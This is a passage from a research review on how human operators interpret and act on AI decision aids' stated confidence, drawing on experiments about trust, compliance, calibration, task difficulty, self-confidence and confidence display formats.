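*Semi-automated CCTV surveillance* (Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore, 2013) found that when a system gave reliable information about its own confidence, operators' workload fell significantly and their spare mental capacity rose. The researchers simulated a system that helps operators detect and track people or objects on security cameras, and varied what it showed about its confidence. They measured how much operators relied on the system, how hard they found the work, and how well they did on a second task, which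 was the measure of spare capacity.

The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Dadashi and colleagues measured the effect of having reliable confidence information, while the 0.3-point increase is the difference between low and high confidence among people who all had that information. Workload was almost the same for students with labels (4.32) and without them (4.44). Tatasciore and colleagues note that earlier studies did find benefits from alarms with several levels, which show how likely a critical event is, and that people in those studies also had a second task. A busy operator can save effort by checking only the doubtful cases, but these students had only one task and no other use for the time.

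Workload can't show whether an operator's rejections were sensible. A camera operator would have less to do either by carefully checking only the doubtful detections or by dismissing all those detections without looking. Applying the acceptance rule to the camera study requires knowing how often detections at each confidence level were right and how often operators accepted them.

Pilots in the icing experiment also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which happened once per session. Every pilot in both groups missed it. Price reports that McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the graph did not demand extra attention. Price rightly objects that the test can't detect a difference between the displays when everybody misses the failure.

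### Trust after a single low figure

The trust ratings in the vehicle experiment can't isolate the effect of one low label, but Spain asked about trust much more often. In the larger radar study, students answered "Do you trust the system's diagnosis?" on a scale from 1 to 5 after every image on which they had help. Average trust was 3.07 when the stated chance of a target was 75%, 2.57 at 50%, and 2.49 at 25%. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

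If students had judged the aid by how informative it was, they would have trusted it least at 50%, when it gave no information, and equally at 75% and 25%. Spain concludes that they took a higher figure to mean the system was better at diagnosis, and calls their low trust at 25% inappropriate.

The trust ratings fit the misreading described at the start of this report, but they also fit another interpretation, because the question students answered was ambiguous. The aid always displayed a message that a target could be present. A student who saw 25% beside that message could reasonably report not trusting the diagnosis, because there was probably no target, and still think well of the system.

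## How low confidence comes to be read as poor performance

An experimenter has to spell out the steps in the misreading to distinguish it from other explanations of results like Spain's. Suppose an operator sees "60%" beside Plan A and wonders why the aid is unsure. They blame a fault in the aid instead of a hard mission, lower their estimate of how often the aid is right, and reject Plan A because it comes from a poor aid. At each step, something else could explain the same rejection.

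| Step in the misreading | Rival explanation | Measurement that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| The operator looks for a cause of the low figure | A cut-off rule: the operator rejects everything below some figure, whatever the cause | Vary the figure in small steps. A cut-off produces a sudden drop in acceptance, and explaining the low figure makes no difference |
| They blame the system | Discounting: they blame the case, and give the advice less weight | Ask how hard the case was, and whether a better aid would have been surer |
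| They lower their estimate of the system's quality | They had a low opinion of automation already | Ask how many of the next hundred recommendations will be right, and compare the answers with those of people who saw no figures |
| They reject the advice | Checking: they look harder and find a reason to disagree | Record time and sensitivity (d′), and see whether they also accept less high-confidence advice |

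The most useful measurement is whether operators accept advice given with 90% confidence less often after seeing many low confidence figures, since none of the rival responses to a low figure would give them a reason to accept such advice less often.

Decision time is a weaker sign of how operators interpret low confidence. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, reports that low AI confidence reduced trust and agreement and made diagnoses take longer. The extra time suggests that participants checked the advice, but performance also fell slightly, so any checking did not improve the results. The drop in trust doesn't show that participants read low confidence as poor performance, because people should trust a recommendation less when it is less likely to be right.

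### How far one low figure should lower an estimate

It is sometimes reasonable for an operator to think less of an aid after it reports low confidence. Suppose the operator doesn't know whether the aid is a good one, which reports 60% confidence on half its missions, or a poor one, which reports 60% on four fifths of them. Both report 90% on the rest, and both are calibrated, so the good aid is right 75% of the time and the poor one 66%. If the operator thinks the two are equally likely, they should expect their aid to be right 70.5% of the time.

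After an operator sees one low confidence figure, the chance that they have the poor aid rises from 50% to 62%, and the expected reliability falls by one percentage point, to 69.5%. After ten low figures in a row, they can be almost certain that they have the poor aid. But if they can see that either aid would report 60% on a particular mission, they learn nothing from that figure about which aid they have.

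Even if an operator is right to rate an aid lower, the lower rating is no further reason to reject Plan A. Each aid is right on 60% of the missions where it reports 60% confidence, so Plan A has a 60% chance of being correct whichever aid recommended it. An operator who discounts the advice for its low confidence, and again because it came from a poor aid, counts the same evidence twice.

### Blaming the model or the picture

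Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, came close to testing where people put the blame. They asked 130 people to correct a model that labelled pictures as cats or dogs. In each of five rounds, the model mislabelled five of 15 pictures and marked those five with a yellow border to show that its confidence was below 80%. The researchers controlled the errors so that one group's mislabelled pictures were all cats and dogs, while the other's were small mammals such as squirrels, which the model had never learned to recognise.

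To explain the errors, people who saw mislabelled squirrels wrote that the model could only recognise cats and dogs, while those who saw mislabelled cats and dogs guessed at the lighting, the angle or the breed. At least some of the second group therefore attributed the errors to the picture.

People did not clearly rate the model higher when its errors were easier to excuse. On a five-point performance scale, they gave it 3.38 when its errors were on unfamiliar animals and 3.14 when they were on cats and dogs. The difference was not statistically significant, although a study of this size could have missed a real gap of up to about half a point. People did find the model easier to understand when its errors were on unfamiliar animals.

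In written comments, some participants called the model reliable because it flagged all its mistakes, while others called it unreliable because it made any. One noticed that the model made errors only when its confidence was low, yet still checked every picture. This is how distrust would spread to high-confidence advice if people read low confidence as poor performance. But the model was obviously wrong about a third of the pictures, so the errors alone could explain the distrust.

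### Confidence as a sign of competence

Research on human advisers suggests why someone might blame the system when its confidence is low. People tend to treat an adviser's confidence as a sign of competence, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This shortcut makes some sense with a stranger, because people who know a subject often have better grounds for feeling sure, and the listener may have no other evidence of competence. It works badly when a good adviser admits being unsure about a hard question.

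In *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, Woo (2025) writes that people consistently prefer confident advice. In five experiments, people also paid little attention to whether an adviser's wording suited the kind of uncertainty. Listeners who notice how unsure an adviser is, but not why, can easily assume the wrong cause.

Woo's later experiments included cases where the information was clear but the adviser was unsure. Participants often became less confident in their own answer even though the adviser agreed with it. This happened most consistently when the adviser was an expert and the participant was much more confident than the adviser. These participants seem to have taken the expert's doubt as a warning about their own answer, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the expert incompetent. A known record may keep people from reading an adviser's low confidence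 as poor performance.

The cleanest test with machines is an experiment that Warren and colleagues ran in June 2025, because each of the 5,151 participants saw only one scripted answer from a chatbot and had no track record to judge it by. About 4,100 of them also saw an indicator of high or low confidence. Those shown high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and those shown low confidence rated it at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation.

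The gap is in the direction the heuristic predicts, but discounting also predicts a lower rating for a low-confidence answer. The gap is also small. In the version with percentages, high confidence was 85% and low confidence was 30%, which should make a large difference to anyone who reads the figure as the chance of being right. High confidence also improved people's opinion of the chatbot slightly, but this didn't last. When participants learned whether the answer was right, those who had seen high confidence lost more trust on average (0.57 points) than those who had seen low confidence (0.41).

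Where people can judge accuracy for themselves, confidence can count against a machine. Capiola, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure about that?*, had the same participants use image classifiers that varied independently in accuracy and confidence. In most comparisons, participants trusted the confident but inaccurate model less than the others. If they had followed the confidence heuristic, they would have preferred the more confident of two inaccurate models. Ingram, Moreton and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier*, found that trust in a working classifier depended mostly on its accuracy, and that showing its confidence did not increase trust.

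Refusing to answer is an extreme way of reporting low confidence. A system that declines the questions it can't handle should be more dependable on those it answers, but *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found no sign that people saw such a system's definite answers as more confident than those of a system that never refused. The refusals didn't make the other answers seem less confident either, which is some evidence against the idea that doubt about one case spreads to the rest. However, the study measured perceived confidence, and trust could have changed differently.

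### When the weaker system is the more certain

Confidence is an especially poor guide to accuracy when someone compares two systems. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, asked 54 online workers to sort questions from phone customers into 21 categories. Some had help from a model trained on 21 labelled examples, and others from one trained on 221. The first model's top suggestion was right 44% of the time and the second's 59%. But the weaker model had higher confidence. It often put a high probability on a single category, whether it was right or wrong, while the stronger model spread its probabilities more widely.

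Anyone who chose between these models by their confidence would therefore pick the worse one. In the experiment, each person saw only one model, and accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the models, so the worse model's higher confidence gave it no clear advantage. This is a weak test because only 35 people had a model to rate.

| | Weaker, more certain model | Stronger, less certain model |
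|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion correct | 44% | 59% |
| People agreed with the top suggestion | 45% | 64% |
| People agreed with it when it was wrong | 11% | 26% |
| People's final accuracy | 79% | 78% |

People without help were right 72% of the time. Desmond and colleagues suggest that the weaker model's confident errors made people distrust it and examine its suggestions more closely. If so, the distrust made people only slightly less likely to accept its correct suggestions. The agreement rates imply that they accepted about 88% of these, compared with 90% of the stronger model's.

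The two models' errors may also have differed in how easy they were to catch. The weaker model got about 44 of the 79 questions wrong, and the stronger one about 32. If the extra errors were on easy questions, people would have caught more of them even without distrusting the model.

### Honest models and their reputations

An experiment with 130 people provides evidence against the idea that low confidence figures damage a system's reputation. One group used a trained image classifier that showed high confidence whether it was right or wrong. The other used one whose confidence matched its accuracy more closely, and broadly, this group thought more highly of its model. Participants had 15 seconds to check each page of 15 cat and dog pictures. Each picture had a green border if the model's confidence was 80% or more and a yellow one if it was lower.

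Alarcon, Jessup and colleagues (2024) reported in *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms* that, over the course of the task, people with the calibrated model came to rate its performance higher and became more willing to rely on it. They also did better at the task.

Meyers, Murry and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, analysed written comments from the same data collection, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Comments expressing trust were at least three times as common with the calibrated model, and comments expressing distrust or calling the model unreliable were roughly half as common. However, the calibrated model also received more neutral comments, and more people described it as not ready for the job. Comments calling it highly reliable were no more common. Meyers and colleagues suggest the neutral comments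 may reflect uncertainty about the model. They give no raw counts or significance tests for these comparisons, so the larger ratios could be based on only a few comments.

These results are evidence against the misreading, but the task made it easy to see when low confidence was justified. Anyone can tell a cat from a dog, so when a picture with a yellow border was mislabelled, participants could see at once that the warning was useful. One participant estimated that the yellow-bordered labels were wrong 95% of the time. An operator who sees 60% beside Plan A can't check the advice at a glance, and it is probably right.

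Other comparisons found no effect on opinions of the system. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that calibrating a model did not change how much people said they trusted it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust*, people rated the AI's overall capability about the same whether it was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that confidence labels did not affect trust. None of these experiments found that people trusted a model less overall when it reported low confidence that was justified.

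### A better classifier that people followed less

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a result that at first looks like people mistaking low confidence for poor performance. In the study, 135 people did the same kind of photograph-sorting task as in the team's 2022 experiment. Each person answered alone, saw a working classifier's advice, and could then change their answer. They learned the right answer after every photograph. Some people saw only the classifier's top choice, and others saw all 16 categories shaded by its confidence in each.

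| Classifier | Effect of showing confidence on the odds of changing an answer | Effect on the odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | Up 56% | Down 23% |
| About as accurate as people | Up 41% | No significant change |
| More accurate than people | Down 30% | Up 14% |

If people without the display changed 40% of their answers, the display would raise this to about 51% with the worst classifier and lower it to about 32% with the best.

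So the best classifier had less influence when people could see its confidence. But their final answers became more accurate, which fits better with people discounting its low-confidence advice than with their wrongly judging it a poor classifier and ignoring good advice. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that people who couldn't see its confidence relied on its good overall record, and deferred to it even when they were sure of their own answer. Those who could see its confidence were able to keep their own answer when that confidence was low.

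The results for the worst classifier are harder to explain. It had the largest calibration error, and the researchers suspect that its confidence figures misled people. If those figures were too high, people may have taken confidence for competence, as the heuristic predicts, or they may simply have believed the inflated figure for each photograph. The researchers note that they can't separate the effects of accuracy and calibration, because the classifiers differed in both. The display also showed alternatives to the top choice, which could have prompted some of the changes. The paper reports what people did with the advice but not what they thought of the classifiers, so it can't show whether anyone's opinion of the system fell.

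### From a lower opinion to less acceptance

There is better evidence for the last step of the misreading, in which a lower opinion of the aid leads operators to reject its advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* found that people trusted a more reliable aid more and were better at accepting its correct advice, but no worse at rejecting its wrong advice. An operator who wrongly thought an aid unreliable might therefore reject more of its correct advice without getting any better at rejecting its wrong advice.

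Operators can also have a low opinion of an aid for reasons other than its confidence figures. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect machines to be flawless and react strongly when they err. If an operator estimates that an aid is right 65% of the time when it is actually right 75% of the time, the experimenter needs a comparison group that sees no confidence figures before attributing the underestimate to them.

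In *Automated decision aids*, Loft (2023) examined what people do differently with a less reliable aid. Participants in an air traffic control task had to detect aircraft on conflicting paths, either with no aid or with one set to 75% or 95% reliability. The analysis used an evidence-accumulation model, in which evidence for each answer builds up over time and the person gives whichever answer reaches a threshold first. Because the model has to account for response times as well as choices, it can distinguish between ways of using advice that lead to the same answer.

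Suppose an answer needs ten units of evidence and the radar display supplies one unit a second. A person working alone answers after ten seconds. If they also count the aid's recommendation as evidence, worth another unit a second, they answer after five, because the advice directly helps trigger the response. A person who treats the aid as an adviser considers its recommendation but still has to base the answer mainly on the display.

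According to the model, people mostly treated the 75% aid as an adviser and counted the 95% aid's advice directly as evidence. The 75% aid had less effect on their choices and response times, and they trusted it less. The more a person counted the advice directly, the more trust they tended to report.

This suggests a more sensitive test for the misreading. An operator who has come to think an aid is poor should need more evidence of their own before accepting any of its advice, so they might still accept advice given at 90% confidence, but more slowly. Discounting alone should slow them down only when the stated confidence is low. Loft compared aids of different reliability, not different levels of confidence from one aid, so nobody has yet tested this prediction with these data.

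### Resisting a confident accusation

People also resist highly confident advice. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. A simulated lie detector, either 54% or 89% accurate, rated each account from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and participants used the same scale.

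People generally moved further from the 89% detector's verdicts when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was "lie", although the researchers had expected them to stay closer. On average, people rated an account 19 points closer to "true" than the detector did when it classified the account as a lie, and five points closer to "lie" when it classified the account as true.

However, a person's rating can be far from the detector's verdict even if they haven't rejected it. For example, someone might privately rate every account at +14, leaning towards belief, and always settle halfway between that and the detector's verdict.

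| Detector's verdict | Person's verdict | Distance between them | Does the person accept the accusation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −45, a confident accusation | −15.5 | 29.5 | Yes |
| −5, a hesitant accusation | 4.5 | 9.5 | No |

This person gives the detector the same weight every time, but ends up further from the confident accusation because they started further from it. They still accept the confident accusation and reject the hesitant one. Averaged over all levels of confidence, accusations would shift such a person's judgement by 19.5 points, and favourable verdicts would shift it by 5.5 points in the other direction, almost exactly what the researchers found. So the distances don't show that people rejected confident accusations more often than hesitant ones.

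The experiment shows that people can waste good advice for reasons other than low confidence. Those advised by the more accurate detector would have done better by copying its verdicts. A randomly chosen true account had a 90% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen false one in the detector's verdicts, but only a 76% chance in the judgments of the people it advised.

Loconte and colleagues offer two explanations. People usually assume that others are honest, and they may hesitate to call someone a liar because false accusations do harm, although the verdicts in the experiment had no consequences. People may also overrate their ability to spot lies. Participants who thought they had outperformed the detector moved further from its verdicts (a correlation of 0.34), even though earlier research has found that untrained people detect lies no better than chance.

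## Hard problems, visible errors and the operator's own judgement

A hard case tends to lower the aid's stated confidence, its accuracy and the operator's own accuracy. If operators accept less advice on such cases, it may be because the stated confidence is low, because they remember that the aid often gets such problems wrong, or because they feel sure of their own answer. The last two reasons could apply even if operators never saw a confidence figure.

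### Needing help and noticing errors

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) describe two opposite ways that difficulty can affect how much operators rely on an aid. Operators who find a problem hard may depend more on the aid because they need help, sometimes even when it performs worse than they do. Earlier researchers compared this to clinging to a "concrete life preserver". But the aid also makes more errors on hard problems, and operators who notice these errors may trust it less and follow less of its advice.

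Several experiments support the idea that people take more advice when they need help. In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018), people with hard estimation tasks were less confident in their first estimates than people with easy ones. They trusted the advice about as much as the other group did, but gave it more weight. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (2021) found in three experiments that people relied more on algorithmic advice when questions were harder. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming had people look for a faint pattern in visual noise. When another agent disagreed with them, people changed their answer 29.5% of the time, and more often when the task was harder.

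*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes an earlier visual search experiment in which people used an aid more when the researchers labelled the task difficult, regardless of how difficult it was. When tasks with that label also carried a higher reward, people relied more on themselves. If operators took a low confidence figure as a sign that the problem was hard, they could therefore become more willing to accept advice.

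The same paper notes that an aid's errors damage trust more on easy problems, because people notice them more. On a hard problem, an operator often can't tell that the advice was wrong until they get feedback.

Accepting advice less often on hard problems can be a mistake or good judgement, depending on whether the aid or the operator is more accurate on those problems. Suppose an aid is right on 90% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. If an operator's own accuracy falls from 80% on easy problems to 50% on hard ones, they should follow the aid whenever the two disagree. If it falls only to 70%, they should follow the aid on easy problems and keep their own answer on hard ones.

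### Avoiding a collision at sea

Pharmer and colleagues tested which effect was stronger in an experiment with 56 psychology students, first reported in a short 2022 paper. Each student steered a simulated ship to avoid another one approaching from the right. A simulated aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. After each problem, the students got a score that combined safety, efficiency and respect for the rules of navigation.

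Of the 40 problems, 32 needed a turn, and the aid recommended the wrong direction on eight of those. A problem was hard if turning left and turning right would leave the ships about equally far apart. The researchers made the aid err more often on hard problems and set its confidence lower for them. All the students saw the same recommendations, but only half saw the confidence figures.

| Difficulty | Problems | Stated confidence | Advice wrong | Compliance, both groups together |
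|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 75–80% | 0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 70–74% | 27% | 73.4% |
| High | 12 | 65–69% | 41% | 64.3% |

The researchers had expected students to follow more advice on harder problems, but they followed less. It would be easy to read the table as showing that low confidence figures put them off. However, the compliance figures include the students who never saw a confidence figure, and showing confidence made no significant difference to anything the researchers measured:

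| | Saw confidence | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with correct advice | 76.2% | 74.5% |
| Compliance with wrong advice | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| Distance between ships after correct advice, in pixels | 50.0 | 47.8 |
| Trust, from 1 to 10 | 7.24 | 8.10 |

The fall in compliance therefore can't be attributed to the display alone. It might still have been steeper among students who saw the figures, but the pooled results can't show this.

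The evidence that the display had no effect is modest. In a Bayesian test, the compliance results were about three times as likely if the display made no difference as if it made one. With about 28 students in each group, the experiment had less than an even chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation.

The stated confidence also varied much less than the accuracy of the advice. It ranged over only 15 percentage points, while the advice was right 59% of the time on hard problems and 100% on easy ones. The stated figures were about right for medium problems, several points too high for hard ones and at least 20 points too low for easy ones. A student who took these figures literally had little reason to treat 67% and 77% very differently, and no way of knowing that advice at 77% was never wrong.

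### How much correct advice the students lost

The advice was wrong more often on hard problems, so compliance would have fallen even if difficulty itself had no effect on the students. Overall, they accepted about 75% of the correct advice and 57% of the wrong advice. If they had kept to those rates at every level of difficulty, compliance would have fallen from about 75% on easy problems to 68% on hard ones, which is roughly half the observed fall.

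When the advice was correct, Pharmer and colleagues found no significant difference in compliance between easy and medium problems, but a small, significant drop from medium to hard. So difficulty did lead the students to reject some good advice, though much less than the table suggests.

The students' rejections made them less accurate overall. A student who accepted every recommendation to turn would have chosen the right direction on 24 of the 32 problems. The average acceptance rates imply that these students chose correctly on 22 at most. Their clearest mistakes were on the easy problems, where they rejected almost one in five recommendations even though every recommendation was correct.

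The students rejected some of these recommendations for a reason unrelated to confidence. They had learned a navigation rule that favours passing behind the other ship, usually by turning right. They accepted 82% of recommendations to turn right but only 70% of those to turn left. On hard problems, where both turns look about equally safe, they may have used the rule to decide.

### Did the students lose trust?

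Pharmer and colleagues think that students learned from feedback that the aid was less reliable on hard problems, so they trusted it less on those problems and therefore followed it less. This is plausible, but the students rated their trust only once, at the end, so the ratings can't show whether they trusted the aid less on hard problems than on easy ones.

The problems also came in random order, so a general loss of trust should have lowered compliance on easy problems too. It can't explain why students followed less advice on the hard ones. To do that, they had to recognise which problems were hard, or at least notice something that went with difficulty. A student who thinks "the aid often gets this kind of problem wrong" is making a sensible judgement about the case, and may still think well of the aid.

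Rejecting advice may also have seemed less risky on hard problems, because either turn would leave the ships about equally far apart. The researchers suggest that overconfidence may have contributed, but they did not ask students how sure they were of their own judgement.

Trust and compliance were correlated in this experiment, at 0.59 among students who saw confidence figures and 0.67 among those who didn't, so trust accounted for 35% to 45% of the variation in compliance. In a companion experiment with 72 students and no confidence figures, the correlation was 0.45, or about 20% of the variation.

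These figures are high for this field. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected correlations between trust and automation use from published experiments. They ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged 0.15, so trust typically accounted for about 2% of the variation in use. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised people's trust ratings twice as fast as their use of the automation.

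Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that trust caused compliance. Students who rate their trust at the end of a session already know how often they followed the aid, and may partly base their rating on that. Because the link between trust and compliance is so loose, an experimenter can't treat a fall in compliance as evidence that people think less of the system, or assume that a fall in trust would make them reject much more advice.

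### Operators who are sure of their own answer

People also follow advice less often when they are confident in their own answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 master's students visual puzzles with eight possible answers each. The students answered, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw a working AI model's answer and could then change their own. They learned beforehand that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but saw no confidence figure for its individual answers.

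The students disagreed with the AI 206 times. They switched to its answer in 82% of cases when their own confidence was lowest and in 36% when it was highest. The odds of switching fell by 42% with each extra point of confidence, after controlling for whether the student and the AI were right.

*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 121 people who predicted whether share prices would rise or fall. Each person read a short summary of a company's call with analysts, made a prediction, saw an AI's prediction and made a final choice. The researchers randomly described each AI prediction as 51% or 80% accurate, so these figures were not a working model's own estimates. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's prediction when their first prediction differed from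 it.

| | Person unsure | Person confident |
|---|---|---|
| All AI predictions | 42% | 23% |
| Correct predictions | 41% | 28% |
| Wrong predictions | 43% | 21% |
| Stated accuracy 80% | 45% | 30% |
| Stated accuracy 51% | 40% | 16% |

Unsure people switched to the AI's wrong predictions about as often as to its correct ones, and its stated accuracy made no significant difference to them. Confident people rejected more of both the wrong and the correct predictions, but they were nearly twice as likely to switch when the stated accuracy was 80% as when it was 51%. Low stated accuracy therefore had its clearest effect on people who were already confident in their own answer. This fits discounting, since people with no view of their own have less reason to reject even weak advice.

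Part of the difference between confident and unsure people comes from how the researchers measured confidence. People gave their prediction on a scale from −100 to 100, and the distance from zero counted as their confidence. Suppose two people move 40 points towards an AI that predicts a fall. One goes from 20 to −20 and counts as accepting the advice, while the other goes from 80 to 40 and counts as rejecting it. Cohen and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people for their answer and their confidence separately.

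Takayanagi and colleagues estimate that adjusting people's self-confidence could improve team performance by nearly 50%. This figure is the relative change in how often people accept correct advice, not a gain in accuracy, and it comes from comparing cases where people happened to be more or less confident. In the same data, less confident people also accepted twice as much wrong advice. Lowering everyone's confidence would therefore help only if the AI were right often enough when it disagreed with them.

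### Confidence in oneself and confidence in an answer

Not every study finds that self-confident people follow less advice. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), 80 students inspected simulated factory products on their own and then said how confident they were. Their answers did not predict how far they later followed a simulated alarm system. Trust predicted only whether they followed the system's all-clear messages, with a correlation of 0.31.

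The students were nevertheless poor judges of whether they or the alarm system was more accurate. They rated their confidence in themselves at 3.48 out of 5 and their trust in the better of two alarm systems at 3.35, although that system was clearly more accurate than they were. Others had a system that was less accurate than they were, but still followed it to some extent and did worse than they had alone. The paper suggests that people see the work as teamwork and feel they should both use the help and contribute something themselves.

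By contrast, Patton found that self-confidence mattered when people chose whether to use an aid. About 150 students ran a simulated warehouse and could switch on an alert that told them when to dispatch a truck. Students who never switched it on were the most confident in doing the task themselves, and those who always used it were the least confident.

In the alarm and warehouse studies, people reported how confident they were in their performance of a task, while Cohen and colleagues and Takayanagi and colleagues asked people how confident they were in each answer. An operator with modest confidence in their own skill can still be certain about a particular case. The evidence from individual answers is more consistent and more relevant to why an operator rejects a particular piece of advice.

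### When confidence justifies rejecting advice

Under the acceptance rule, a confident operator is right to reject conflicting advice if their confidence reflects strong enough evidence about the case. Confidence that has little to do with accuracy does not justify rejection. The students in the uninhabited-vehicle study were justified in rejecting advice given at 60% confidence, because they were correct 82% of the time on their own.

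In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, students solved only 37% of the puzzles without help, but their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. They seem to have been overconfident, though the gap can't be measured exactly because the confidence scale doesn't correspond to percentages. Going by the reported percentages, the AI was right in 108 of the 206 disagreements, and students rejected its answer in 38 of those 108. Some of the most confident students may still have had good reason to keep their answers.

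Experts can also hold on to their own answers too firmly. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 online experiment in which 223 dermatologists judged whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant. The dermatologists answered, saw advice that the researchers had set to be right or wrong, and answered again.

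| Before the advice | Cases | What the dermatologists did |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist wrong, AI right | 1,384 | Switched to the right answer in 139 |
| Dermatologist right, AI wrong | 569 | Kept the right answer in 487 |

The dermatologists kept their own answer in 1,732 of these 1,953 disagreements, and the AI was right in 72% of the cases where they did. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point with the advice, but would have risen by about 15 points if they had accepted the AI's answer every time. However, this measure treats calling a malignant lesion benign as no worse than calling a benign one malignant, and a doctor may reasonably refuse to call a suspicious lesion benign just because the AI does. More experienced dermatologists followed the AI less.

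Making a judgement first may encourage this resistance. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people who had already decided whether two faces matched were sceptical of AI advice that contradicted them. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they made a mistake, but no more confident when they accepted correct advice. In many of the experiments on self-confidence, people also answer before seeing the advice, so they may reject it more often than they would if they saw it from the start.

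Overconfidence is a particular risk on hard problems, because people don't always notice that they are doing worse. When Patton made the warehouse work more difficult, students' accuracy at dispatching trucks fell from 63% to 57%, but their confidence in that task did not fall significantly. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* did find lower confidence on hard tasks. When confidence doesn't fall with accuracy, operators may reject good advice on the problems where they most need help, even if they believe the aid's figures and think highly of it.

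To distinguish this from operators treating low confidence as a sign of a poor system, researchers would need to compare operators who are equally sure of their own answers but see different confidence figures from the aid. They would have to ask about self-confidence before showing the advice, because *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that receiving advice makes people more confident in themselves. They would also need to vary the aid's confidence separately from the problem's difficulty, as the vehicle study did by assigning its labels at random.

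## How wording and display change acceptance

When advice has a 60% chance of being right, a designer can show that chance as "low", "somewhat confident", "60%", "right 6 times in 10" or a bar. The advice is equally good each time, so an operator who knew exactly what each display meant would respond to all five the same way. But operators have to guess much more about the meaning of some displays than others.

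| Display | What it adds | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | A warning that takes no time to read | The cut-off, and whether the advice is more likely right than wrong |
| "Somewhat confident" | A rough degree of confidence | The cut-offs, and how many stronger and weaker labels there are |
| "60%" | The chance itself | How this advice compares with the aid's other advice |
| "Right 6 times in 10" | The chance, and a reminder that it describes a group of similar cases | Which cases count as similar |
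| A bar | A quick visual comparison | The exact value, and the ends of the scale if nobody has marked them |

An aid choosing between two options should never be less than 50% confident in its recommendation, so a designer could reasonably start the confidence bar at either 0% or 50%. A confidence of 60% fills more than half of a bar that runs from 0% to 100%, but only a fifth of one that runs from 50% to 100%. Both bars are accurate, but the advice looks much worse on the second.

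How an operator interprets a confidence label also depends on the other labels available. In the uninhabited-vehicle experiment, "somewhat confident" was the lower of two labels, and students learned that it meant 60%. If the aid had also used "slightly confident" and "not confident", an operator who didn't know the percentages could reasonably have judged the same advice more reliable.

### Cut-offs behind a label

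Researchers do not agree on where high confidence begins. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, point out that one earlier study counted 75% as high confidence and another counted it as medium. Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, explain that organisations that report expert judgements often deal with this by publishing a scheme that ties each phrase to a range of numbers. But an operator who knows the range still can't tell where a particular piece of advice falls within it.

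Suppose an aid marks all advice below 85% confidence as "low". Half of this advice is right 80% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, so advice with this label is right 65% of the time. An operator who is right 70% of the time without the aid should keep their own answer whenever they see the label, which gives 70 right decisions in 100. If they could see the percentages, they would accept the 80% advice and keep their own answer for the rest, which gives 75.

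Research on eyewitnesses suggests the same. Seale-Carlisle, Grabman, Dobolyi and Dodson (2025) had witnesses rate their confidence on scales of 3, 6, 21 or 101 points, and found that ratings on the finer scales better predicted whether an identification was accurate. This is only indirect evidence about decision aids, because the study tested how well people report their own confidence, not how they respond to a machine's.

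An experiment with traffic-light colours shows how a cut-off can change decisions. In 2025, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt asked 104 people to answer ten customer emails, as reported in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (2026). A simulated AI ranked eight prepared replies to each email. One group saw the AI's confidence in each reply as a decimal, and the other saw it as a coloured light. The AI ranked the correct reply second for two of the emails.

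| Confidence in the top reply (wrong) | Confidence in the second reply (right) | Correct answers with decimals | Correct answers with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, yellow | 0.24, red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57, yellow | 0.43, yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

In the first case, the change from yellow to red may have steered people away from the right reply. In the second, both lights were yellow, so they didn't show that the AI had rated the wrong reply higher. But hiding the AI's ranking helps only when the ranking is wrong, and a calibrated AI's first choice is right more often than its second.

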